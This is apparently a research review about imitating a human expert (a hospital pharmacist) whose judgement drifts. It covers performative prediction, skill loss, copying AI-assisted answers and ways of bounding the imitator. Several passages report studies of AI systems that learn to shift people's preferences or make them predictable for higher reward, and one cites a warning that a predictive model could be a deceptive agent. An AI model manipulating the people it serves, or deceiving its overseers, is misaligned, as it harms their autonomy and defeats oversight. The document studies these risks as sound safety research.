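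The bound depends on whether a pharmacist's habits settle or keep drifting. Suppose a trainee starts 40 points away from her eventual habits and halves the distance every month. Her average gap is about 3.3 points over two years and 0.7 points over ten. An experienced pharmacist who drifts by half a point a month throughout her career has an average gap of 5.8 points over two years and 30 points over ten. The theorem still holds for her, but its bound gets worse every year.

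It also offers a partial answer to the problem that nobody can copy the person someone will become. If she is converging, an imitator that copies her now will on average end up doing nearly as well as one that had her final judgements from the start. But she can converge without improving. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the supervisor gets better at the task, though their theorems don't require this assumption. A pharmacist who gradually settles into approving everything meets the theorems' conditions as well as one who becomes an expert.

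The experiments used a planning algorithm as the supervisor instead of a human. The algorithm improved as it learned how the robot moved, and a network was trained to imitate it. The network kept up with the algorithm on two simulated tasks and on a real surgical robot, and it was 20 to 80 times faster to query.

### People who don't fit any of the models

Realizability, the assumption that some model on the list matches the demonstrator exactly, is hard to believe even for a person who never changes. Cohen and colleagues accept that it fails in many settings, and they hope that others will relax it. Several recent papers do, though most were not written with a changing person in mind.

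*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the assumption impractical and studies an expert who may lie outside the learner's class of policies. That class contains only stationary policies, so a pharmacist who treats the same order differently next year is outside it. The method looks for a policy that performs well under every reward function in a given class, rather than one that copies her. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) allows the expert's policy to vary over time. Its proof compares the learner with a stationary policy that produces the same overall frequencies of situations and actions as the expert. If the pharmacist approves at a rate of 0.9 in one period and 0.2 in the next, and both periods count equally, this stationary policy approves at 0.55, though she never followed such a policy.

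*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem. The learner has a record of the expert's decisions in one setting but only the situations that arose in a second. It builds a small set of rival policies and stops as soon as one of them disagrees with its own policy. In one extension, the two settings have different experts, and neither has to be in the learner's policy class. The bounds on the learner's regret and on how often it stops unnecessarily then include a term that grows with the square root of the mismatch, as well as terms that shrink with more data.

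The mismatch is the smallest achievable probability that a single policy departs from either expert at least once in a whole run. This could suit a pharmacist whose later decisions differ only on new kinds of order, because one policy could match her December decisions on the old orders and her July decisions on the new ones. It doesn't help if she reverses herself on the same order, because no single policy can match both decisions. Rare departures on single orders also add up over a run. If a run is a day of 200 orders and the best policy departs from her on one order in 10,000, the mismatch is about 2% and its square root is 14%. Goel and colleagues prove this part only for deterministic policies. Their simulated moon lander experiment changes the wind and the initial push but not the expert.

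The learner also never sees the second expert's decisions, so it can't detect that she now rejects a familiar order. It can only recognise situations where the old decisions are a poor guide.

Mou and colleagues study an expert who changes, and they cite measurements of how quickly people change. In one mammography study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In a set of image-labelling sessions, nine people who had passed the attention checks became more than 10 points less accurate from the first half to the second. A window of several weeks would average out these changes.

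Their system combines a classifier with a network that reads the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, and decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle each case. They tested it on image labelling with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. It did 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points better than a system that ignores time. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

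Most of the gain came from the network learning during training when the expert's accuracy would drop. When the researchers withheld all feedback on her answers, the system's accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, contributing up to 0.58 points when one annotator's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points. Recurring changes such as tiredness therefore seem to need fairly little feedback to follow once the system has seen the pattern, but it still has to query the person to detect a single unexpected change, like the pharmacist's course in May.

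Mou and colleagues' system uses information about tiredness to give the expert fewer cases when she is likely to be wrong. An imitator that follows the pharmacist faithfully would use the same information to reproduce her late-morning mistakes.

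## When the imitator changes the person it copies

Tiredness would affect the pharmacist whether or not the hospital had an imitator. Other changes happen to her only because it has one, and they can come about in three ways:

- **Lost practice:** The imitator handles most of the orders, so she gets less practice.
- **Influence:** She sees what the imitator decides and her own standards move towards it.
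- **Assisted answers:** She uses an AI system to answer the imitator's queries, so the answers are only partly hers.

An imitator that follows her will copy the results of all three.

### Losing practice

The fairness condition concerns who made each decision, which Cohen and colleagues record in the history as q. At each step, q is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action and 0 if the imitator did. A demonstrator is fair if her policy, given the history so far, doesn't depend on any earlier q. The environment is fair if the next observation doesn't depend on any q up to and including the present step. A fair pharmacist would treat the next order the same way after any two histories with the same orders, decisions and results, regardless of who made the decisions.

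A pharmacist who gets rusty isn't fair, because she is in good practice after deciding 50,000 orders herself, but not after a year in which she decided 500 and the imitator decided the rest, even if every decision was the same. Better logging doesn't help. If the hospital adds the number of orders she handled each day to the history, as an observation, her policy could depend on that number instead of on q. But the number depends on q, so the environment is then unfair.

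The doctors can also make the environment unfair, because they might write orders less carefully when they know a program will check them. The hospital could prevent this by not telling the doctors who checks each order, but it can't hide from the pharmacist which orders she decided herself.

Theorems 1 to 3 don't need fairness, because they let her policy depend on the whole history, including who decided what. If some model on the imitator's list describes how her skills decline without practice, the queries still become rare and the imitator still converges to her, but by then she is a less skilled pharmacist than the one the hospital chose to copy.

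Theorems 4 and 5 do need fairness, because they compare what happens under the imitator with what would have happened if the pharmacist had made every decision. Theorem 5 limits the probability of bad events. Theorem 4 limits the total KL divergence between the two courses of events to an amount that grows with the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. Both proofs rest on the earlier factor of 1 + θ, which limits how much more likely an action is under the imitator than under her. The limit still holds when she is rusty, but the comparison is then with the pharmacist who decided only 500 orders. The proofs multiply these factors over all the steps and treat the result as a comparison with the pharmacist who decided all 50,000, which is valid only if she would behave identically in both cases.

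The difference could be large. Suppose she would wrongly approve a fatal dose once in a million orders when in practice, and once in 10,000 when out of practice. Over a year of 50,000 orders, the chance of at least one such approval is 4.9% if she is in practice and 99.3% if she is not. An imitator that perfectly copied the out-of-practice pharmacist would have zero error by the measure in Theorem 3, but would almost certainly approve a fatal dose within the year.

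### What happened to endoscopists

These error rates are invented, but there is some evidence that clinicians do get worse in this way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four endoscopy centres in Poland had introduced an AI tool that helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. According to The Hospitalist, the centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

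The 19 endoscopists were all experienced. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

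Random assignment makes it less likely that doctors were saving the easy patients for unassisted examination, but it doesn't make the two periods comparable, because nobody randomised when the tool arrived. The review lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

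The researchers had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected, so they were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. This may be partly a statistical effect. A centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, even if nothing changes.

If the fall is real and the tool caused it, these doctors dropped six points in a few months, as much as the pharmacist in the earlier examples drifts in a year. An imitator trained on their unassisted work from before the tool would keep the higher detection rate, while one that kept learning from them would pick up the lower one. The doctors also kept doing colonoscopies throughout, some of them without the tool, so they gave up far less practice than a pharmacist who hands over 99% of her orders.

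### Influence from what the imitator does

The imitator can influence the person it copies without violating the fairness condition. Suppose the pharmacist becomes more relaxed about a drug pair because she sees it approved every day, and would become just as relaxed if the approvals were her own. Her policy then depends on the past decisions but not on who made them, so she is fair. If the list also contains a model of how she reacts, all five theorems apply.

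Theorem 5 then offers some protection, because in the comparison world she also sees a stream of approvals, all her own, and people get used to their own decisions too. If she could never have come to approve a tenfold overdose through her own decisions alone, the imitator won't lead the hospital to approve one either, as long as the true model stays in the top set.

The theorem gives much weaker protection against bad habits she might have picked up anyway. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she would have stopped checking kidney function within twenty years without the imitator's influence. The bound is so loose that the imitator could make this nearly certain without violating it. The bound also covers only events that appear in the sequence of actions and observations, so it doesn't cover her losing interest in kidney function until she has an order where it matters.

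People also probably don't react to a program's decisions exactly as they would to their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot describe a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy on average, and chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw this network's judgements while doing the task became more likely to choose "sad" themselves.

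In their experiments, Glickman and Sharot found more amplification between people and AI than between people. They attribute this partly to the AI exaggerating the bias in its data and partly to how people regard AI systems. The second cause is a problem for fairness. If the pharmacist gives an approval more weight because a program made it, her policy depends on who decided, and Theorems 4 and 5 no longer apply. The participants made quick judgements about faces and similar material, so the effect may differ in size for a professional with rules to follow and years of experience.

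### Small errors that add up

An imitator can change a person a lot even if its behavior always stays close to hers. The following calculation uses a simple model with invented numbers.

Suppose the pharmacist approves some borderline order 20% of the time. Every week, engineers refit the imitator to her latest answers, and its approval rate always ends up one percentage point above hers. She sees its decisions, and her rate moves halfway towards its rate. In the first week the imitator approves the order 21% of the time and she moves to 20.5%. In the second week it approves 21.5% of the time and she moves to 21%. Her rate rises by half a percentage point every week, so after 100 weeks she approves the order 70% of the time.

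An examiner who compared the imitator with the person it copies every week would have found a gap of only 0.01 each time. Yet the imitator caused the whole change in her approval rate. If the hospital had never installed it, she would still be approving 20% of these orders.

This happens only if the errors go mostly in one direction. If they were as likely to be too low as too high, she would typically have moved by only about 0.05 after 100 weeks. But the hospital could easily produce errors in one direction by running a program that always takes the pharmacist's more likely choice instead of choosing at random with her probabilities. If she approves an order 70% of the time, the program approves it every time, and her approval rate then rises to 85%, 92.5% and 96% over three weeks.

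A person usually has something to pull her back toward her starting rate, such as a guideline, a colleague who disagrees or her own memory of how she used to decide. If she returns 5% of the way each week, the shift stops growing at 0.1, because 5% of 0.1 is 0.005, which offsets what the imitator adds each week. The table shows the shift after 100 weeks for an imitator that is always 0.01 too high.

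| How far she moves towards the imitator each week | No pull back | 1% pull back each week | 5% pull back each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the gap | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10% of the gap | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1% of the gap | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The shift is therefore a serious problem only if she is quite suggestible or the imitator's error is larger than 0.01. Nobody has measured these quantities for a professional working beside an imitator. The assumption that she moves halfway in a week is probably too pessimistic, because a pharmacist can look up the right dose.

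A snapshot influences her too. Suppose new evidence about the drug would have raised her approval rate by 0.01 a week, from 0.2 to 0.7 after 50 weeks. The hospital runs an exact copy of her as she was in December, which keeps approving orders at a rate of 0.2, and each week her own rate also moves halfway towards the copy's. Her rate never rises above 0.22, because at that point half the gap between her and the copy is 0.01, which cancels the week's increase from the evidence.

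The snapshot's measured staleness would be only 0.02, and the hospital might conclude that an old record was still an accurate guide to what she thinks. The record would be accurate because it had stopped her from learning. Whether that is harmful depends on the change it prevented, since the same influence would also have stopped her from becoming careless.

Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem, "reward lock-in", in systems that maximise a person's initial reward function. Such a system may have an incentive to keep the person as she was, because it evaluates everything by her original preferences. They note that periodically relearning her preferences wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a locked-in person may just repeat that she wants things to stay as they are. The snapshot in the example has no goal, but it also keeps the pharmacist nearly as she was. If the hospital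 made a new record of her after 50 weeks, it would install nearly the same program.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Researchers call this kind of feedback *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that affects the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a model stops fitting the data, the usual response is to retrain it on new data. But the new model changes the outcomes again, so the data change after each retraining.

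They write D(m) for the distribution of outcomes that results from using model m. There are then two ways for a model to be the best:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit the data it produces any better. Formally, m* is stable if it minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(z; m)] over all m, with the outcomes z always drawn from D(m*).
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce. It minimises E[ℓ(z; m)] with z drawn from D(m), so the outcomes change along with the model.

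The difference is easiest to see in their example of a biased coin, which also works for the pharmacist. Suppose the imitator approves a certain kind of order at a rate of 0.5 + m, and the pharmacist approves it at a rate of 0.6 + 0.3m. If the imitator approved half of these orders, she would approve 60%, and her rate rises by 0.3 percentage points for every percentage point the imitator's rate rises. The loss is the squared difference between the imitator's rate and her actual decision, which counts as 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection.

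If the imitator starts at 60%, she moves to 63%. The engineers retrain it to 63%, and she moves to 63.9%. They keep retraining it until both reach a stable point at about 64.3%, where the imitator matches her exactly and further retraining changes nothing. At that point, m is 0.1/(1 − 0.3).

But a lower loss is possible. At the optimum, m is 0.1/(1 − 2 × 0.3), or 0.25, so the imitator approves 75% of the orders and she approves 67.5%. The imitator is now wrong about her rate by 7.5 points, yet its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 at the stable point. The imitator's exaggeration has made her decisions more consistent and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than being wrong about her rate adds to it.

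Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a unique stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence on outcomes is weak enough. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts. A pharmacist could behave a little like this if she became suspicious whenever the imitator was lenient and relaxed whenever it was strict. The engineers would then keep retraining it from one extreme to the other.

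*Performative Prediction* also shows that under similar conditions every stable point lies close to every optimum, and the distance shrinks as the influence gets weaker. A later paper, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), shows that this doesn't always hold. It gives an example where the methods for finding stable points end up at the model with the highest loss.

The loss measures how well the imitator predicts the pharmacist, not how patients fare, and for the hospital this is a bigger problem than high loss. Suppose the imitator approves orders without regard to kidney function because she does, and she does so because the imitator always has. They agree about every order, so the imitator is stable and may even be optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that can't be shown to be suboptimal using the data it produces.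 The hospital could collect her answers for another ten years and find no evidence that something had gone wrong.

The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same outcomes whenever someone uses it. This isn't quite true with people, because they remember things. In the weekly example without a pull back, the pharmacist would eventually agree with any version of the imitator that the hospital left in place. Every approval rate from 0 to 1 would then be stable, and the hospital would have no reason, based on her answers, to prefer the one she started with.

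### Does an imitator have a reason to make people predictable?

In the coin example, making the pharmacist more consistent reduces the loss. It would be worrying if the imitator learned to do this deliberately, but ordinary retraining doesn't teach it to. Retraining treats her latest answers as given and fits the imitator to them, which leads to the stable point. To find the optimum, training would have to account for how she would have answered if the imitator had been different. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) similarly describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as counterfactual.

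The querying imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed doesn't act to lower its future loss either. How it weighs its models and chooses its actions doesn't depend on whether a decision will make the person it copies easier to predict later.

This can change when someone selects among imitators. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that can perform better by changing their own future data. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning algorithm behaves as if it didn't, and "revealed" if the algorithm would learn to act on it. They test which algorithms reveal the incentive to change future data.

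In the simplest test, a program has to predict two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the best score at that step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The program can therefore get a better score later by accepting a slightly worse one now. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added an *outer loop*, which trains many programs at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. In large populations, the programs often learned to make worse predictions now for better ones later, even though each was still trained only to predict the current numbers.

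A hospital chain could create an outer loop without meaning to if it ran a slightly different imitator at each of 20 hospitals and each year replaced the ones that agreed least with their pharmacists. If a pharmacist approves a type of order 70% of the time, a perfect imitator agrees with her on 58% of those orders, because both are partly random. If she approves it 95% of the time, a perfect imitator agrees with her on 90.5%. An imitator that had made its pharmacist more rigid would therefore score higher than an equally accurate one that had not changed its pharmacist, and the chain would copy it to other hospitals. Customers who buy whichever product has the best agreement score would have the same effect.

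Training a system to maximize only its immediate reward doesn't always work either. In a second test, cooperating lowers the program's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues used a standard method called Q-learning, set it to ignore all future reward and added no outer loop. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It rarely changed its action, so it usually cooperated again after cooperating, and it credited the present action with the reward from the previous one.

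They also simulated a news service whose readers become more interested in whatever it shows them and leave if they don't like it. With the outer loop, the recommendation program learned to predict clicks faster and changed the readers' interests more. This happened only for programs that were right more than 60% of the time, so the problem may become visible only once a system is fairly accurate. The simulated readers were built to be influenced this way, and all the experiments were small, so the results show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive, but not how often this happens with real people.

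Carroll and colleagues studied how planning further ahead affects whether a reward maximiser influences a person. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the first attempt to influence him reduces the system's reward by 100 points, and each later attempt adds 100. Influencing him therefore increases the total reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. They prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence the person whenever she would give it a higher average reward afterwards.

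Planning only one step ahead isn't a complete solution, since influencing a person can sometimes improve a system's score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. An imitator could have the same problem if it showed the pharmacist a suggested answer with each query and its score depended on whether she agreed. Even if it planned only one step ahead, it could improve its score by making suggestions she was likely to accept without thinking.

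An AI system rewarded for changing people's minds might be very good at it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results don't measure how much a program influences people who merely see it approve drug orders. A faithful imitator of the pharmacist should also be only about as persuasive as she is, which is an advantage of imitation over maximising a reward.

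So training a pure imitator on one answer at a time gives it little incentive to make people predictable, although the people who select and score imitators may create one. Even without that incentive, an imitator can still change the person it copies. The pharmacist moved from 20% to 70% because of a small constant error, and the imitator had nothing to gain from it.

Giving the imitator the opposite incentive, to keep people as they are, wouldn't be a good idea either. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no reason to change someone's preferences is different from having a reason to preserve them, and that the first is often better. People should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

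### Answers written with AI help

The pharmacist can also mislead the imitator even if she hasn't changed. Suppose she gets ten queries on a busy afternoon, asks an AI assistant about nine of them and enters whatever it suggests. The imitator learns from all ten answers as if they were her judgement.

If the person uses the imitator as her assistant and copies most of its suggestions, it learns mostly from its own output. Suppose she copies its suggestion on 90% of queries and answers the rest herself, and each weekly refit leaves the imitator 0.01 above the answers she enters. That gap stays at 0.01, but the gap between the imitator and what she thinks grows until it levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1. If she copied half of the suggestions, the second gap would level off at 0.02.

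Copying also makes it much harder to notice when she really changes her mind. The earlier rise in her rejection rate from 10% to 30% took about 30 answers to detect. Suppose she now takes 90% of her answers from an assistant that still rejects 10% of orders, and nobody logs what it suggests. The rejection rate in her answers then rises only from 10% to 12%, which takes about 2,200 answers to detect. At two queries a day, the delay grows from 15 working days to more than four years.

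Using the imitator as the assistant also breaks the fairness condition. Its suggestions depend on its models' weights, which change only after queries, so her answers depend on which past orders it referred to her. Realizability is also harder to believe, because a model that predicts her answers would have to include the imitator, which contains a long list of models of her.

One could reasonably object that people have always used tools. A pharmacist who checks a reference book still makes the decision, and her answer may be better for it. A hospital might even prefer to copy the pharmacist together with her software assistant. But the reviewers who decided to trust her in December studied her decisions, and they would have to study the assistant too. If a software company updated the assistant in March, the hospital's demonstrator would change overnight, even though the pharmacist had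 not learned or forgotten anything.

Some people who are paid to supply human answers use AI to produce them. For their 2023 paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the text itself that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Summarising text is unusually easy to hand over to AI, and a crowd worker paid by the task has more reason to do so than a hospital pharmacist who could lose their licence. But language models have become far more capable since then, so a pharmacist today could hand over much harder questions.

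The snapshot can also be affected. It is older than the imitator, but the pharmacist may already have been asking a chatbot about difficult orders during that year. Some of the 50,000 decisions would then partly reflect the chatbot's advice, and the record wouldn't show which ones.

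## Combining an old record with the present person, and estimating the person without AI

The hospital has reasons to distrust both the pharmacist's December record and her present answers. *Constructive Alignment*, summarising the framework of Carroll and colleagues, notes that imitation methods favour the early preferences people reveal in their demonstrations. The hospital could instead replace the record from time to time, let the old and present versions limit each other, estimate who she would have become without AI, or build a copy that keeps studying her.

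### Replacing the record after a review

Suppose the hospital uses the December snapshot for a year and then considers a new one. The procedure could go like this:

1. Each week, the pharmacist decides a sample of orders without seeing what the imitator would do with them.
2. After a year, engineers fit a new imitator to these decisions while the old one stays in use.
3. They run both versions on the same 50,000 orders and list the orders on which the approval probabilities differ most.
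4. A panel goes through the list, asks the pharmacist for her reasons, and accepts or refuses the new version.
5. If the panel accepts it, the hospital freezes it and uses it for the next year.

If she drifts by half a percentage point a month, staleness peaks at about 6 points just before each replacement, instead of growing for as long as the hospital runs the system. The comparison in step 3 also has no answer noise, because engineers can read each program's probabilities directly. They learn exactly how the replacement would behave differently, but they can't tell whether a difference comes from her or from the fitting.

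All this depends on a panel that can tell good changes from bad ones and whose own standard hasn't changed. The pharmacist is a poor judge of the new version because it decides as she now does, so its decisions will mostly look right to her. Her colleagues know her work, but they have spent the year watching the same imitator. Pharmacists from a hospital without an imitator would be more independent, while such hospitals still exist. The hospital could also give the panel a written standard from the year it chose her, which wouldn't change but would go out of date, as the old kidney limit did.

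The panel also needs more than a list of changed decisions, because many of them will probably be close calls, on which two fitted versions can differ even if she hasn't changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and asking them directly what they want the system to aim for.

Even a careful panel can approve a large change through a series of small ones. Suppose it rejects any version of the imitator whose approval rate for some dangerous kind of order is more than 3 percentage points above the previous version's. If the rate rises by 2 points each year, the panel accepts every change. After ten yearly reviews, the rate is 20 points above the original's, an increase the panel would have rejected in a single step.

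A limit on the distance from the first version would prevent this. With a limit of 10 points, the panel would refuse the sixth replacement. But it would also have to refuse a version that follows a new guideline and reverses her old decisions on some orders, unless it can make exceptions for justified changes. Repeated exceptions, each with a plausible reason, can then lead as far from the original as many small steps would.

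*Constructive Alignment* proposes a more exact limit of this kind, called bounded influence. It compares a person's expected preferences under an AI system with her expected preferences under some baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system has to satisfy

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B,

where δ is the largest permitted shift and B is a total budget. In the earlier example, an imitator with a small constant error raised her approval rate by half a point every week, so Δ(t) = 0.005t. If δ is 0.05, the imitator breaks the first limit in week 11. If B is 1, it breaks the second in week 20, when the sum reaches 1.05. The paper describes δ as a limit on a single step, but Δ(t) is the whole distance from the baseline, and that is why the limit catches slow changes.

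Because the formula compares averages, it can miss some large effects. If a system made her equally likely to become very strict or very lax, her expected approval rate might not change. Someone also has to choose the baseline and estimate what she would be like under it. The paper suggests minimal intervention as the baseline for some settings and a human tutor for education.

### Letting both versions limit the imitator

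The hospital could instead use both versions for every decision. Write D(a) for the probability that the December pharmacist takes action a on some order, and N(a) for the present pharmacist's probability. Under a *double limit*, the imitator takes each action with the smaller of the two,

P(a) = min{D(a), N(a)},

and refers the order with whatever probability is left over. Suppose she would have approved an order with probability 0.9 and rejected it with probability 0.1 in December, and would now approve it with probability 0.6 and reject it with probability 0.4. The imitator approves it with probability 0.6, rejects it with probability 0.1 and refers it with probability 0.3.

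The referral rate equals the total variation distance between the two versions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. This is because the double limit removes probability from the December version only for actions that she now takes less often, and the total removed equals that distance. The hospital can therefore use the referral rate to measure how much she has changed. With drift of half a percentage point a month, the imitator would refer about 12 of its 200 daily orders after a year.

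This extends the rule by which the querying imitator takes the lowest probability among its credible models. Nobody seems to have published it as a way of handling a person who changes, but *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses similar arithmetic to combine several AI models when only some of them are safe. In each round, the method picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average over all the models. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

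With two models, s = 1 and a single round, this is the double limit. The method draws an approval with probability 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6, and accepts it with probability 0.6/0.75, so it outputs an approval with probability 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.1 for a rejection, which leaves a 0.3 probability of abstaining. A second round would reduce the probability of abstaining to 0.09 but raise the approval probability to 0.78, above the present pharmacist's 0.6. A hospital that wants to keep both limits can therefore allow only one round.

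The imitator's own decisions are then at least as safe as those of the safer version. It won't approve the July anticoagulant order, because she now rejects such orders. If she stops checking kidney function, it still won't approve the orders she would have caught in December. The double limit also prevents the slow climb from a 20% approval rate to 70% in the imitator's own approvals, because they can't exceed the December rate by more than the copying error.

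The design needs accurate estimates of both versions to work as described. Estimates of the present pharmacist are noisy because they come from a limited number of queries. If engineers estimated a steady approval rate of 90% from 100 answers at each date, the two estimates would differ by about 3.4 percentage points on average even though she hadn't changed, and the imitator would refer orders unnecessarily. The old record also provides no meaningful limit for a drug that arrived in March.

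The most serious difficulty is that the old record no longer limits the overall result if the present pharmacist decides the referred orders. In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, she approves 60% of the referred orders and rejects 40%. The overall probability of rejection is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, more than twice the December limit. The table shows the overall probability of approval for two cases that are more serious.

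| Who decides the referred orders | She has become careless (approval 0.01 then, 0.81 now) | The dose limit has dropped (approval 1 then, 0 now) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so the order waits | 0.01 | 0 |
| The present pharmacist | 0.66 | 0 |
| The December copy | 0.02 | 1 |
| Either version, chosen at random before the limit applies | 0.41 | 0.5 |

Sending referrals to the present pharmacist works better than sending them to the December copy if she has learned something since then, but worse if she has become careless. Letting every referred order wait keeps both limits, but a patient may need the drug today.

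The last row comes from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which describes a variant of consensus sampling that avoids abstaining. The method stores the answers it rejects and returns one of them if every round fails. With two versions, s = 1 and one round, the only answer it can store is its first draw, so it returns that draw whether or not it accepts it. The result is a plain average of the two versions, and neither limit holds. With more models and more rounds, the method can be more selective about what it returns.

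The hospital could get most of the benefit by requiring a second human signature for any referred approval. If the second pharmacist would approve the dangerous order only 1% of the time, independently of the first, its overall probability of approval falls from 0.66 to about 0.02 in the careless case and stays at zero in the dose-limit case. But the second pharmacist must know this year's guidelines and not have picked up the same bad habits from the imitator, so the hospital needs somebody much like the first pharmacist as she would be without AI.

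### Estimating the pharmacist without AI

One way to estimate that person is to keep some pharmacists away from AI. Suppose a hospital chain gives the imitator to a randomly chosen half of its pharmacists, including ours. Over a year, the approval rate for one kind of order falls from 60% to 45% among the pharmacists without it, while our pharmacist's rate falls from 70% to 65%. If her rate would also have fallen by 15 points without the imitator, it would now be 55%, so the imitator has apparently raised it by 10 points.

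The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that she would have been typical. If pharmacists' individual changes typically differ from the average by about 10 points, a group of 100 shows the average change to within about 1 point, but it doesn't show whether she would have changed by that amount. The estimate for her could easily be wrong by 10 points, which is as large as the effect itself. Comparing the two groups would still show quite accurately whether the imitator influences pharmacists in general.

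Keeping the comparison group unexposed gets harder every year. Pharmacists who use the imitator also train new colleagues and help write guidelines, so its influence can reach people who have never used it. The unexposed pharmacists would have to avoid chatbots too. If the imitator turns out to help patients, the hospitals would be withholding it from half of them to measure its side effects.

Records from before the imitator arrived can't contain its influence. Engineers could remove the imitator's decisions from the history they give a frozen learner and let the learner make its own. But the real history only shows how patients responded to the treatments they received, so the engineers would have to guess how those patients would have responded to different ones. Old careers can show how quickly pharmacists used to change without AI, but not how a pharmacist without AI would have responded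 to a drug that appeared in 2030.

A predictive model might fill that gap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could use a model that only predicts, by giving it conditions and reading its predictions. One strategy is to have it predict how humans would solve a problem without help from AIs. The hospital could do this by giving an order a date from before it started using the imitator and having the model predict what the pharmacist would have decided.

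Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is better than having people solve the problem themselves mainly if the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligent AI already existing. Otherwise, the model may predict what such an AI would write instead of what people would write. They also warn that the model could itself be a deceptive agent, in which case its output would be unsafe even if it looked like a prediction of humans.

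The hospital would face a milder version of this problem. A model trained on recent records may have learned that pharmacists often enter what an assistant suggests. Its predictions for a pharmacist in 2030 would then include the assistant's influence. An earlier date might remove that influence, but only if the model treats the date as correct. Suppose the order is dated 2019 but is for a drug developed in 2028. If one record in 1,000 has the wrong date and one order in 100 from 2030 is for that drug, a wrongly dated order from 2030 has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. A genuine 2019 order for that drug is much less likely. A good model would therefore treat the date as wrong and predict the pharmacist of 2030, including any effects AI has had on her.

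Nobody can query the person without AI, so the hospital can't check these estimates directly. It can test the methods on pharmacists who did avoid AI, by predicting their present decisions from their old records and comparing the predictions with what they actually decide. If a method works for 50 such pharmacists over three years, that is a reason to trust it for similar people over the same period. For a pharmacist who has worked beside an imitator for twenty years, the hospital may have no way to test the method, because there may be no similar pharmacists who avoided AI for that long.

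### Copies that advise or study the original

Cole Wyeth, who suggested searching for a person's own learning algorithm, described two plans in 2025 that involve continued contact between people and more capable systems. He worked out the earlier one, ARAD (adversarially robust augmentation and distillation), with Abram Demski. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a *principal*, a person whose values the designers are willing to rely on.
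2. Build an *advisor* that is slightly smarter than the principal.
3. Let the principal consult the advisor under strict rules, which should ensure that the advice doesn't make the principal worse off on average, by the principal's own values.
4. Record what the principal does with this help, and train an imitator on the record.
5. Make the imitator the new principal and repeat the process with a smarter advisor.

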